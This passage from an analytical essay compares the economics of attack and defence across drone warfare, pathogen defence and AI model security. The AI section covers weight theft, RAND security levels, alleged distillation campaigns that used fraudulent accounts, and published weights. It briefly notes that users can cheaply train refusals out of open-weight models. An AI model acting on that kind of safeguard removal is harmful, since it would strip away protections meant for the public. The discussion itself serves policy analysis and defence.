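Russia responded by fitting jet engines to its drones. NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) reports speeds of up to 650 km/h, which leave little time to detect and intercept a drone. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, thought a fast enough interceptor could be designed, but that the obstacle was making it cheaply in large numbers.

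In the formulas, the interceptors raised D and the jet engine lowered P. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish technology that lets both sides field more of what they have from technology that changes the contest success function. The jet engine is the second kind, and nobody could have predicted its effect from any amount of data on ordinary Shaheds.

Ukraine stopped 89% of ordinary Shaheds and 66% of jet-powered ones in October 2026, according to the Ukrainian General Staff's figures in Delo.ua. A jet drone was therefore about three times as likely to get through. At these rates, Russia has to launch about nine ordinary drones, worth about $640,000 in total, for each one that gets through. Jet drones bring down that cost if they are priced below about $216,000 each.

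Ukraine was also getting better at stopping jet drones. In late September, Zoria (2026) reported a 55% kill rate in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. A few days later the air force claimed a record 84% in one daytime raid, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). The October average of 66% suggests that this raid was unusual. Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, if the captured documents that President Zelenskyy described are genuine. All these rates come from Ukraine, which has reasons to exaggerate them but also reasons to tell its allies how much is getting through.

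It is hard to say whether defence against drones can reach saturation. Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, leaving about 1,600, some of which probably crashed or missed. If both sides doubled their numbers and Ukraine destroyed the same percentage, about 3,200 would get past the defences each month, as in the missile model. Ukraine is also a very large area to cover with short-range interceptors. Saturation seems more likely around a single power station than over a whole country.

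Delo.ua estimates that if attacks continued at October's pace, Ukraine and its partners would need $4.3 billion to $5.1 billion a year to intercept 58,000 drones and 600 missiles. About $2 billion of that would go on stopping ballistic missiles. The remaining $2.3 billion to $3.1 billion is roughly half the $5.5 billion Russia would spend launching about 78,000 drones a year at $70,000 each. But Ukraine's economy is only about a tenth the size of Russia's, so without help Ukraine would spend a larger share of its economy than Russia would. Delo.ua also assumes two shots per kill and a supply of interceptors for jet drones, though Ukraine was not yet mass-producing those interceptors.

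### What the ratio leaves out

A defender who pays more than the attacker isn't necessarily losing, because the cost ratio leaves out the damage the attack would have done. The retailer EVA estimated that the destruction of its distribution centre near Kyiv cost it about a billion hryvnias, or $22 million, for the property alone. A million-dollar missile that prevented such a loss would cost far less than it saved. Delo.ua shows how to calculate the value of a defence with an invented example. If a hit does $2 million of damage and an extra layer of defence cuts the chance of a hit from 20% to 15%, that layer is worth up to $100,000 per attack.

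A defender can also run out of interceptors before it runs out of money. Patriot missiles that can stop a ballistic missile cost about $5 million each. In an attack on 7 November 2026, Ukraine shot down only four of 36 ballistic missiles, and Zelenskyy blamed a shortage of interceptors. A week earlier the US government had approved the sale of 500 more, but deliveries might not start until late 2030. Ballistic missiles, which are not cheap, were getting through far more reliably than drones.

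American forces had faced this cost problem earlier, in the Red Sea. From November 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked shipping there, and US destroyers shot down many of its drones with missiles costing around $2 million each. Estimates of a Houthi drone's cost start at about $2,000, which would make each missile 1,000 times as expensive as the drone. Even if a drone cost $20,000, the missile would be 100 times as expensive. The Navy reported no hits on its own warships, but most container lines sent their ships round Africa. Whether the Houthi attacks succeeded therefore depends on whether success is measured by warships hit or by trade diverted.

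American pilots later used APKWS rockets against Houthi drones, which sharply reduced the ratio, although an F-16 costs the US about $25,000 an hour to fly. Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, reports that the United States and its allies had used up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days before they turned to Ukraine for help in March 2026. Cheap interceptor drones had existed for months by then, but the US military hadn't bought them.

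### The sceptics of 2022

Before the Shahed became famous, most debate about drones concerned larger aircraft that drop bombs or fire missiles and fly home. Azerbaijan's use of them against Armenia in 2020 persuaded many commentators that cheap drones favour attackers and let poor states fight like rich ones. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) disputed both claims in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, after studying the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh.

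They describe air warfare since the 1960s as a contest between hiding and finding, in which an aircraft that the enemy can see will probably not survive. Drones are vulnerable too, because air defences can shoot them down and jammers can cut their links. They also don't make up for a force's weakness, since they need trained crews and expensive supporting equipment. According to the summary of the evidence in Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare*, drones worked in the three wars when skilled, well-equipped forces used them against much weaker enemies, and worked less well once the enemy had advanced air defences. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*, which members of the same team published in July 2022, found similar weaknesses in the early fighting in Ukraine.

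A footnote makes clear that their conclusions were about drones heavier than 600 kilograms, while a Shahed weighs about 200. *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023) repeated the argument for large drones such as the American Reaper and the Turkish TB2, and it has held up reasonably well for those.

The rule about hiding doesn't apply well to drones that nobody expects to get back. It matters to an air force because an air force needs its aircraft to survive. A Geran-2 is destroyed even when it succeeds, so its owner can accept that nine out of ten will fail and send more. A high rate of interception was enough to defeat the large drones of 2020, but it doesn't stop this kind of attack.

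The evidence better supports the sceptics' other claim, that drones don't cancel differences in power. Russia is the stronger side, and it launches these weapons by the thousand. Ukraine's interceptors also depend on radars, communications and trained pilots, much as Calcara and colleagues would expect. But the Houthis disrupted world trade with far fewer resources. Scholars have been slow to account for such mixed results, and *The drone revolution?* criticises the debate for still dividing into proponents and sceptics with little in between.

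### Whether the balance changes at all

If defenders keep adapting, new technology may do little to change the balance between attack and defence in the long run. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) offers evidence for this view. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable change in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war each year shows almost no long-term trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to air strikes.

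His explanation is that every attacker also has to defend. Invaders must hold the territory they take, and hackers need secure computers of their own. A technology that makes attack easier therefore both helps and threatens the same people, so the balance of power between them may hardly change.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI policy, replied that deaths in war do not measure the balance, because the death rate covers the whole world rather than a particular pair of opponents. The theory also doesn't predict whether easier attack should raise or lower deaths. Easier attack should make wars more frequent but shorter, and the First World War killed millions of people largely because neither side could break through. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, which is hard to explain if conquest never became easier.

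O'Keefe also thinks a temporary advantage for attack can do lasting harm. A people conquered in a decade when attack was easy gains nothing if defence recovers in the next. He sees a trend in the same data on deaths, with the worst wars killing a growing share of humanity since 1600. That may be partly because wars grew to involve more of the world. The English Civil War killed several per cent of the people in the countries that fought it but hardly affected the world total, whereas by 1914 wars involved whole continents.

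O'Keefe is right on the narrow question of measurement, because war deaths can stay flat while the balance between attack and defence swings widely. Readers of Tabarrok's post pointed to examples of such swings, including castles and the cannon that made them obsolete. The post is better evidence that these swings have not usually changed how many people die in wars between states.

This is little reassurance about the attackers Bostrom worries about. Wei Dai pointed out in reply to Tabarrok that a person who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease is not also a defender. The essayist Gwern Branwen added that the graph cannot show weapons that states could have built but never did, such as nuclear bombs designed to leave long-lasting radiation. Only a few governments have been able to build such a bomb, and none had a use for it, so we can infer little from their restraint about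 what would happen if many people could build one.

Another commenter made an argument about timing, though he wasn't sure he believed it. If defenders need a fixed time to respond because humans have to make some decision, then speeding up everything else favours the attacker. A week's delay matters much more when an attack takes a day to prepare than when it takes a year. The formulas above leave out timing because each describes a single round in which both sides have already spent their money.

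### When easier attack leaves states better off

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that making attack easier lowers the welfare of states only up to a point. In their model, welfare then partly recovers as the advantage of attack keeps growing. Most writers on the subject assume that states are worse off when attack is easier.

The model has two identical states. Each has an income of 1 and spends a share a of it on arms. They divide between them some disputed issues worth g. If one of them attacks, it wins with probability p, and p rises as the technology favours attack. The loser disappears. The winner takes all the disputed issues and the loser's territory, worth r, pays a cost c for the war, and never has to buy arms again. Both states count next year's income at d times this year's. In the simplest version, with the payoffs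 rearranged, attacking is better than staying at peace when:

p × (g − c + d(1 + r)) > d(1 − a) + g/2

With the invented values d = 0.9, g = 0.5, r = 0.5 and c = 0.3, if each state spends 20% of its income on arms, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above about 63%. If each spends 40%, the threshold falls to about 51%. War becomes more attractive as states spend a larger share of their income on arms, because victory would remove that expense.

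When defence has a large advantage, a small army is enough to deter an attack, and both states are at peace and well off. As attack becomes easier, each state has to spend more on arms to deter the other, and their welfare falls. Eventually deterrence fails and there is war. The worst case is when neither attack nor defence has much advantage. An extra soldier then has the most effect on who wins, so both states arm heavily and the war is long. If attack becomes easier still, striking first matters more than having the larger army, so the states spend less on arms, and wars are short and decisive.

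Bressler and colleagues illustrate this with Japan, where hundreds of warlords fought for more than a century because none of them could conquer and hold much land. Better organisation and new technology then allowed three successive leaders to unify the country, and a long peace followed. China's Warring States period ended similarly after improvements in siege warfare.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* urges caution about its result. States are still best off when defence has a large advantage, and joining together by agreement is better than conquest. Leaders have also tended to overestimate how easy attack is. Germany expected a quick victory over the Soviet Union in 1941, as Iraq did over Iran in 1980, but both ended up fighting wars of attrition that lasted years. The paper had not been peer reviewed when this version appeared in October 2024.

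The model's recovery in welfare also depends on conquest, because after a war one state absorbs the other and nobody has to arm again. A Geran-2 can burn down a warehouse and a pathogen can empty a city, but neither can occupy territory. If such attacks became very easy, the survivors would still have rivals and have to pay for defence.

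## What defence against a pathogen costs

A drone destroys one target at most, and Ukraine learned to stop most drones for less than they cost to build. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so the attacker pays only to cause the first few cases, however many follow.

A pathogen can be expensive to defend against even if it does not spread from person to person. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. *Medical Spending for the 2001 Anthrax Letter Attacks* (Zacchia and Schmitt, 2018) put the medical bill at about $177 million and found that the largest part went on people who sought preventive treatment with no sign of exposure. Researchers at Concordia University put the clean-up at $320 million, according to Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today*. Together that is about $100 million for each death, not counting the FBI's investigation.

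Much of this money was spent on testing places that had no anthrax. Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011) reports that laboratories ran more than a million tests on 125,000 samples. The Concordia researchers counted 26 buildings that needed testing and only seven that needed cleaning. By late November 2001 a third of Americans were taking precautions with their post, according to a poll that the US National Academies cite.

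COVID-19 gives an idea of what a contagious agent can cost, wherever the virus came from. In October 2020 the Harvard economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutler and Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, assumed that the country would largely contain the disease by the following autumn. Their appendix adds up four losses:

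- **Output:** $7.6 trillion, the gap between official forecasts for 2020 to 2030 made before and after the pandemic began.
- **Early deaths:** $4.4 trillion, from 625,000 deaths at $7 million each.
- **Lasting illness:** $2.6 trillion, for survivors of severe disease.
- **Anxiety and depression:** $1.6 trillion, from 79 million extra sufferers at $20,000 each.

This was a forecast, and it was wrong in both directions, because the economy recovered faster than the official forecast had predicted but many more people died. *Assessing the impact of one million COVID-19 deaths in America* (Silva, Goosby and Reid, 2023) puts the welfare loss from the million deaths by May 2022 at $3.57 trillion. That is about $3.6 million per death, roughly half the value that Cutler and Summers used, so the total depends heavily on the value assigned to each life. *Closing the Deal* (G20 High Level Independent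 Panel, 2025) puts the global loss of output at about $13.8 trillion through 2024, but this figure is partly a projection because it comes from a 2022 paper.

Even the lowest of these figures is more than 100,000 times the $30 million that Aum Shinrikyo is often said to have spent on nerve gas. As a defence, Cutler and Summers proposed spending $75 billion on testing and $25 billion on contact tracing, together over 3,000 times Aum's reported spending. They expected this to prevent losses 30 times as large, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What might COVID cost the U.S.?* (2020).

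### A millionfold in a hundred days

Money is no help if it buys a defence that arrives too late. Suppose the number of new cases doubles every five days. After t days, each case at the start has become

2^(t ÷ 5)

cases. In 100 days there are 20 doublings, which make one case into about a million. A response that begins five days sooner faces half as many cases, and one that begins 15 days sooner faces an eighth as many. No outbreak can keep this up for long, because the pathogen runs out of people to infect and frightened people stay at home, but the formula is a fair guide to the early weeks.

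Whether an outbreak grows at all depends on how many people each case infects. Call that number R. If a defence blocks a share b of transmission, each case infects R × (1 − b) others, and the outbreak shrinks when this is less than one, which means

b > 1 − 1/R

If each case infects three others, the defence has to block more than two-thirds of transmission to make the outbreak shrink. For a disease as contagious as measles, where each case infects about 15 others, it has to block more than 93%.

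The two calculations are consistent, because with an R of three, cases double every five days if about eight days pass between one infection and the next. The table uses those values to compare defences that differ in strength and starting date.

| Share of transmission blocked | Starting | New cases on day 100 for each one on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | About 1 million |
| 50% | First day | About 170 |
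| 60% | First day | About 10 |
| 70% | First day | 0.3, and falling |
| 95% | Day 100 | About 1 million, then falling fast |

A defence that blocks half of transmission cannot stop this outbreak, but if it is ready on the first day, the outbreak will be about 6,000 times smaller after 100 days than it would otherwise be. That helps far more than a nearly perfect defence that starts on day 100.

Weak defences can also combine. If two of them each block 45% of transmission and work independently, 30% gets through, and each case infects 0.9 others instead of three. Real measures block less in combination because they overlap, since the same cautious people tend to adopt all of them.

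In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argues that governments rely too much on vaccines, which cannot keep up with a fast virus. His example is omicron, the variant of the COVID-19 virus that scientists in southern Africa identified in November 2021. A hundred days later, it had infected a quarter of people in the United States and perhaps half of those in Europe.

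### The hundred-day vaccine

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 group of rich countries adopted in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. A typical new vaccine takes eight to ten years, according to Koblentz. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress, judges the target "not yet achievable in many areas" in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). It describes treatments as the weakest part, with few in development and the steepest cuts in funding.

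A few months later, an outbreak of Bundibugyo ebolavirus in the Democratic Republic of Congo tested the system. In May 2026 an emergency declaration followed the first reports. Bundibugyo is a relative of the virus that killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. Regulators had approved a vaccine against the West African virus in 2019, but many researchers doubted it would work well against Bundibugyo, according to WXXI News' *What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain* (2026). The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a non-profit that funds vaccine development, committed about $62 million to three new candidates. Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, offered up to $40 million to help create a market.

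The response was very fast by past standards. Lurie and Kelland (2026), who both work for CEPI, report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that the emergency declaration came 12 days after the first reports to the World Health Organization, compared with 138 days in West Africa. The first volunteers received an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first reported case. In July, Premium Times' *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* reported that Oxford University's candidate had gone from concept to clinic in eight weeks and that its Indian manufacturer had already stockpiled about 620,000 doses.

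At that point there were about 2,500 confirmed cases. By 30 November, when the same vaccine entered a trial of whether it prevents the disease, there were over 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). Confirmed cases therefore rose almost fivefold while doses existed but nobody yet knew whether they worked.

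Ebola, which spreads through bodily fluids, is also a comparatively slow disease. Swissinfo's *Ebola vaccine* reports that the World Health Organization had counted 4,449 cases by 12 August. The total less than tripled in the next 110 days, and at that pace even a late vaccine can save many lives. If cases had been doubling every five days, they would have doubled 22 times in the same period.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat thinks large language models are improving disease surveillance, the search for new uses of existing drugs, and the design of antigens, the parts of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise. Its examples are a CEPI project called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine and MIT's VaxSeer, which helps choose strains for flu vaccines. It also warns that AI tools for biological design could make it easier to create dangerous pathogens.

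Esvelt wrote in 2022 that scientists could design a vaccine of the newest type within 24 hours of reading a virus's genome, and that testing, approval, manufacture and above all distribution took the rest of the time. Faster design would therefore save at most a day. To get vaccines to people much sooner, AI would have to shorten trials and delivery, where much of the delay comes from recruiting volunteers, getting permission and moving doses along bad roads. AI could still help a great deal if its designs were more likely to work first time, or if it produced vaccines for diseases such as HIV, for which ordinary methods have failed.

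### Defences that can be ready on the first day

The other layers of defence have to be in place before an outbreak starts. Esvelt sorts them into measures that delay an attack, detect it, or protect people from infection. He co-founded SecureBio and the SecureDNA Foundation, which work on early warning and on screening DNA orders, so he has an interest in some of these measures. The costs of the first four layers below are his figures from 2022, and prices may have changed a good deal since.

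| Layer | Cost | Lead time | Works against | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-synthesis screening | Little for governments; companies pay for checks | Must be in place before anyone places an order | Mainly agents on a list | New US rules in November 2026 |
| Early detection | Under $1 billion a year for all US ports of entry | Must already be running | Any agent that spreads | Detection still limited in the outbreaks of 2025 |
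| Protective equipment | Under $300 a person | Days, from a stockpile | Any agent that spreads through the air | No suitable design in 2022 |
| Germicidal light | $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres | Years to test and install | Most airborne agents | Effect on real outbreaks untested in 2022 |
| Vaccines | About $100 million in early commitments for Bundibugyo | Months at best | Usually one agent or close relatives | First Bundibugyo vaccine in an efficacy trial in November 2026 |

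In **screening**, companies that make DNA to order check each request against a list of dangerous sequences. Esvelt thinks a secure system covering every order could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. He wanted governments to make screening compulsory as soon as a free system was available. Screening is aimed at individuals, and he does not expect it to stop well-resourced actors. It also does nothing about natural outbreaks or an attack that has already happened. AI models that predict what a piece of DNA does could, in principle, help companies assess orders that the list cannot settle, but this would add to the expert time each doubtful order already takes.

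**Early detection** could work against agents that nobody has seen before. Esvelt proposes reading all the genetic material in wastewater samples from airports and other ports of entry, and looking for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. A computer can detect that pattern without identifying the disease behind it. He estimates that a basic version for the world's main air hubs could cost as little as tens of millions of dollars a year.

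An early-warning system helps only if people act on it, so a response has to be ready. With 15 days' warning, that response would face an eighth as many cases as it would otherwise. The system would help most with a disease that spreads for a long time before anyone feels ill, as HIV did, because doctors would have nothing to notice. If a disease kills within a week or two, hospitals might raise the alarm nearly as soon.

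**Protective equipment** would keep a society running while the disease was still spreading. Esvelt proposes a comfortable respirator with a battery-powered pump that filters the air, good enough for people to keep working during a very lethal pandemic. By his count, 4.6% of Americans supply food, water, energy and policing. Including health care and critical manufacturing raises that to about 10%, and he suggests stockpiling respirators for one person in seven to be safe.

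It isn't clear whether his $300 is for each worker or each resident. For the United States, the total would be about $14 billion if it is for each worker and about $100 billion if it is for each resident. The country could afford either, since it stood to lose trillions from COVID-19. Respirators for a seventh of the population would help mainly by letting everyone else stay at home without running out of food or electricity. They would not block two-thirds of transmission by themselves.

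Cleaner indoor air protects even people who take no precautions. Better ventilation works, but Esvelt considers it expensive and often noisy at the airflow rates aircraft use. He is more hopeful about ultraviolet light with wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometres, which kills viruses and bacteria but does not seem to get through the outer layer of the skin or eyes. In laboratory tests, a small dose removes about 90% of the pathogens in the air. In 2022 there were too few safety studies to justify the strongest lamps, and nobody had tested whether the light reduces infections in a human population.

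Esvelt expects employers to pay for the lamps because common infectious diseases cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017, or about $2,000 per worker. At 2022 prices, this was optimistic. If ten people share 100 square metres of office, the lamps cost $1,000 to $2,000 per person each year, so they would have to prevent between half and all of those losses to pay for themselves. Office lamps also can't prevent the colds that workers catch on trains or from their children. His case depends on cheaper light sources. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) at these wavelengths existed, but he said they needed to become at least 50 times more efficient to compete.

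### Whether defence can cover every way in

Garfinkel and Dafoe left open whether defence against pathogens can reach saturation. For a contagious disease, a defender can get most of the benefit well before that point. Once each case infects fewer than one other person on average, every release leads to a limited outbreak. If the average is 0.9, the expected total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or ten cases for each original one, including the original. An attacker could still do more harm by infecting more people at the start, as a sender of anthrax letters could by posting more letters, but would no longer cause millions of further cases without further effort.

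Broad physical defences make this goal more plausible than vaccines do. A filter or a germicidal lamp does not have to match a particular virus, so a country can install it years before anyone knows which disease is coming. The number of buildings and essential workers is large but limited, so a country could work through them all. These defences also reduce ordinary illness, which gives a government reason to want them even if it doubts every forecast about terrorism. That matters because Esvelt's own forecast, that tens of thousands of people will soon be able to start a pandemic alone, depends on practical skills being much less of an obstacle than Ouagrham-Gormley found.

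In *Envisioning a World Immune to Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on global risks, considers what it would take to stop every infection by having people live and work behind the barriers that the most secure laboratories use. He guesses that some rich countries could do this with today's technology if they had years of warning, but that it would take most of their economic output, as the Second World War did. He does not expect any country to spend that much because of a speculative risk. Stopping every infection therefore seems out of reach, except perhaps at a few protected sites.

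The cheaper goal of holding each case below one new infection, on average, is still hard to meet. The defender does not know which agent to plan for, and a standard that easily stops a disease with an R of three would fail against one as contagious as measles. The protection has to work across a whole population, including in crowded homes, where no employer will install lamps. It also has to work every day, because an attacker can choose when to strike and needs to succeed only once. A detection network that costs $1 billion a year will have cost $20 billion after 20 quiet years, and finance ministries will question the spending every year.

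Governments have so far not funded defence against pathogens reliably. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that the United States closed Project NextGen, which was developing better COVID-19 vaccines, and a group of research centres looking for antiviral drugs. Britain, Germany and France also cut spending on international health and research. A former official told WXXI News that the American research division that helped run vaccine trials during the West African Ebola epidemic "is now gone". In June 2026, while the Bundibugyo species of Ebola was spreading, the chairs of the G20 panel said there was still no standing fund to buy, stockpile and deliver countermeasures for the different Ebola species, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *G20 High-Level Independent Panel on Financing Pandemic Preparedness and Response*.

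These cuts are hard to defend on cost. The G20 panel cites an estimate that future pandemics will cost the world over $700 billion a year on average. In 2021 it had asked for an extra $15 billion a year for prevention and preparedness, which would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by little more than 2%. The estimate depends on guesses about how often pandemics happen, but even if it were ten times too high, the spending would pay for itself by preventing about a fifth of the losses. The main obstacle to broad defence seems to be sustaining spending between emergencies, and the defences most likely to last are those that people would pay for anyway. Germicidal light might become one of them, but in 2022 it was among the least proven defences.

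A cheap pathogen might hurt weaker states more than the strongest ones. An epidemic that began as an attack on a rich country could spread to countries with far fewer respirators, laboratories and hospital beds. The G20 panel estimates that in 2022 rich countries spent $122 per person on preventing and preparing for pandemics, while lower-middle-income countries spent $2.60 and low-income countries $3.50. Outside sources paid for 78% of the spending in low-income countries, and by 2025 many of the largest donors were cutting back.

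## How an expensive AI model becomes cheap to hold

An AI model has three costs. Its developer pays to train it, anyone else who wants it has to get a copy of the weights, and whoever has the weights needs computers to run them.

Training is the expensive part. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) repeats a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million. Such figures usually leave out salaries and failed experiments, and the newest models probably cost far more.

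Copying an AI model costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits in a one-terabyte file. Sending that file over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about 2.2 hours, and a disk big enough to hold it costs around $100. If the original model cost as much as GPT-4, that is nearly 800,000 times the price of the disk.

However, the size of the file gives it some protection that a short recipe or a small sample of bacteria lacks. The same transfer would take three months over a connection limited to a million bits a second. RAND recommends that developers who want to keep out foreign intelligence agencies use hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights.

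Running the model costs little per answer. In 2024 RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A thousand tokens make about 750 words, so a text as long as a novel would have cost about 67 cents. Prices for the best models have since risen. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives $50 per million tokens for output from Anthropic's Fable, or almost $7 for the same novel. This customer price includes Anthropic's margin.

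Someone with a private copy of a model needs hardware to run it. A model with a trillion weights needs about a terabyte of fast memory, which means a server with roughly eight specialised chips. The server costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy, or tens of dollars an hour to rent. Storing each weight less precisely makes the model smaller but usually a little worse. Much smaller models run on a good home computer.

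### Stealing the weights

The study came from RAND's Meselson Center, named after the biologist who warned senators about cheap weapons in 1969. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined five security levels, each of which should usually stop the matching class.

| Security level | Attack it should stop | Examples of attackers |
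|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who try every target at once |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Skilled individuals; capable groups on a low-priority job |
| 3 | Attempts by crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, rich terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers | Intelligence agencies that can run over 100 such operations a year |
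| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A few states, on rare occasions |

The experts largely agreed about what criminals can do but disagreed much more about what states can do. RAND counted 38 ways to get at a model's weights and judged that eight were probably feasible only for the top two classes of attacker. It thinks such assessments may well be too optimistic, because most operations by the strongest states never become public.

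States also have an advantage of scale. An agency that has already paid for its tools and staff can attempt one more theft quite cheaply, whereas a newcomer has to pay for everything first. For the same reason, germ weapons cost a large programme less per attack than they cost a small group. A state does not have to be rich to have this advantage. North Korea is weak by almost any economic measure, but RAND cites claims that it spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, so it could still be a formidable thief.

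Developers say more about the security they aim for than about what they have achieved. In 2025 Google DeepMind adopted RAND's security levels as targets in its safety framework, with higher levels for more dangerous models. The same year, Anthropic introduced stronger protection for Claude Opus 4, meant mainly to stop criminals and other attackers without state backing. No leading developer seems to have claimed level 5. Outsiders can hardly check these claims, because if companies published the details of their defences, they would help thieves.

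The known leaks happened after developers had given copies of their models to outsiders, and none required a strong state. By early 2024 RAND counted one case, or arguably two, in which a model among the best of its time had leaked. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta had started giving it to approved researchers. The French company Mistral later confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. A determined state may be the hardest thief to stop, but a careless or idealistic person with legitimate access can weaken a developer's control just as much.

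### Learning from another model's answers

Companies often use distillation to make versions of their own models that are cheaper to run, by training a small "student" model on a larger model's answers. Rivals can do the same without permission if they can ask the larger model enough questions.

Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of this. In February, it said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three of them had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September the accusations covered seven companies, and Anthropic's count for Alibaba had risen to 151 million. The September figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en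 secreto* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

The other three companies in September were Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. MiniMax had already accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges alleged in February. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and used its replies as training data. If so, the two companies got these questions for free from customers who thought they were talking to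 a Chinese model.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. In June, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the *Global Times*, the Chinese state newspaper that published their article. They quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a common technique and said the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list less than three months after the article appeared.

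Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute and supports American limits on chip sales to China, which the accusations help to justify. But on 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of mining American models since 2024, Exame reports. Their list included StepFun, which was not among the seven companies Anthropic named. The disagreement arises partly because it is hard to say where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, as Fortune (2026) observed in February.

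Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges does not measure how much the student models learned. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report seem too few to explain much of its success. Alibaba's alleged 151 million could explain more. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens and cost as much as output from Fable, the exchanges would have cost Alibaba about $15 million. That is a rough guess, and the models it allegedly used were cheaper than Fable, but it is well below the price of training a leading model from scratch.

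Alibaba would still have needed a good model of its own to train on those answers, and the chips to do it. A student model also learns only what its developer thinks to ask about. Distillation therefore makes training cheaper but does not replace it. The companies in the table could use it because they already had laboratories, engineers and money, which a terrorist group lacks.

Developers can make distillation harder. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic later said that new defences had cut the extraction of Claude's written reasoning, the most valuable material for training, by 90% to 99%. It admitted that it had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round those defences, and that it expected distillers and developers to keep adapting to each other indefinitely. It also said that distillers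 spread their requests across several suppliers, so no company can solve the problem alone.

### Publishing the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, others can get the model without stealing or imitating it. Pilz and colleagues note that the developer can then no longer set rules for the model's use or charge for it. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train the refusals away at little cost.

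Publication also gives everyone else the results of distillation by rich companies. Several of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude publish the weights of their models. If a student model learns something dangerous from Claude and its developer then publishes the weights, people who could never have asked Claude a hundred million questions can simply download the result.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best private ones. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap at about a year. In late 2025 it estimated the average gap at about three months. Open-weight models had improved a lot in that time, but Epoch had also changed its method. Its earlier estimate was based on individual tests, where the gap ranged from five to 22 months, and the later one on an index that combines many tests.

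A government would most like to know how far the best open-weight model is behind the best model in existence, and neither figure measures this. Companies often use a new model internally for months before they release it, so this gap is larger than the gap to the best model on sale. Developers can also prepare a model for well-known tests, which makes it look stronger than it is in ordinary use.

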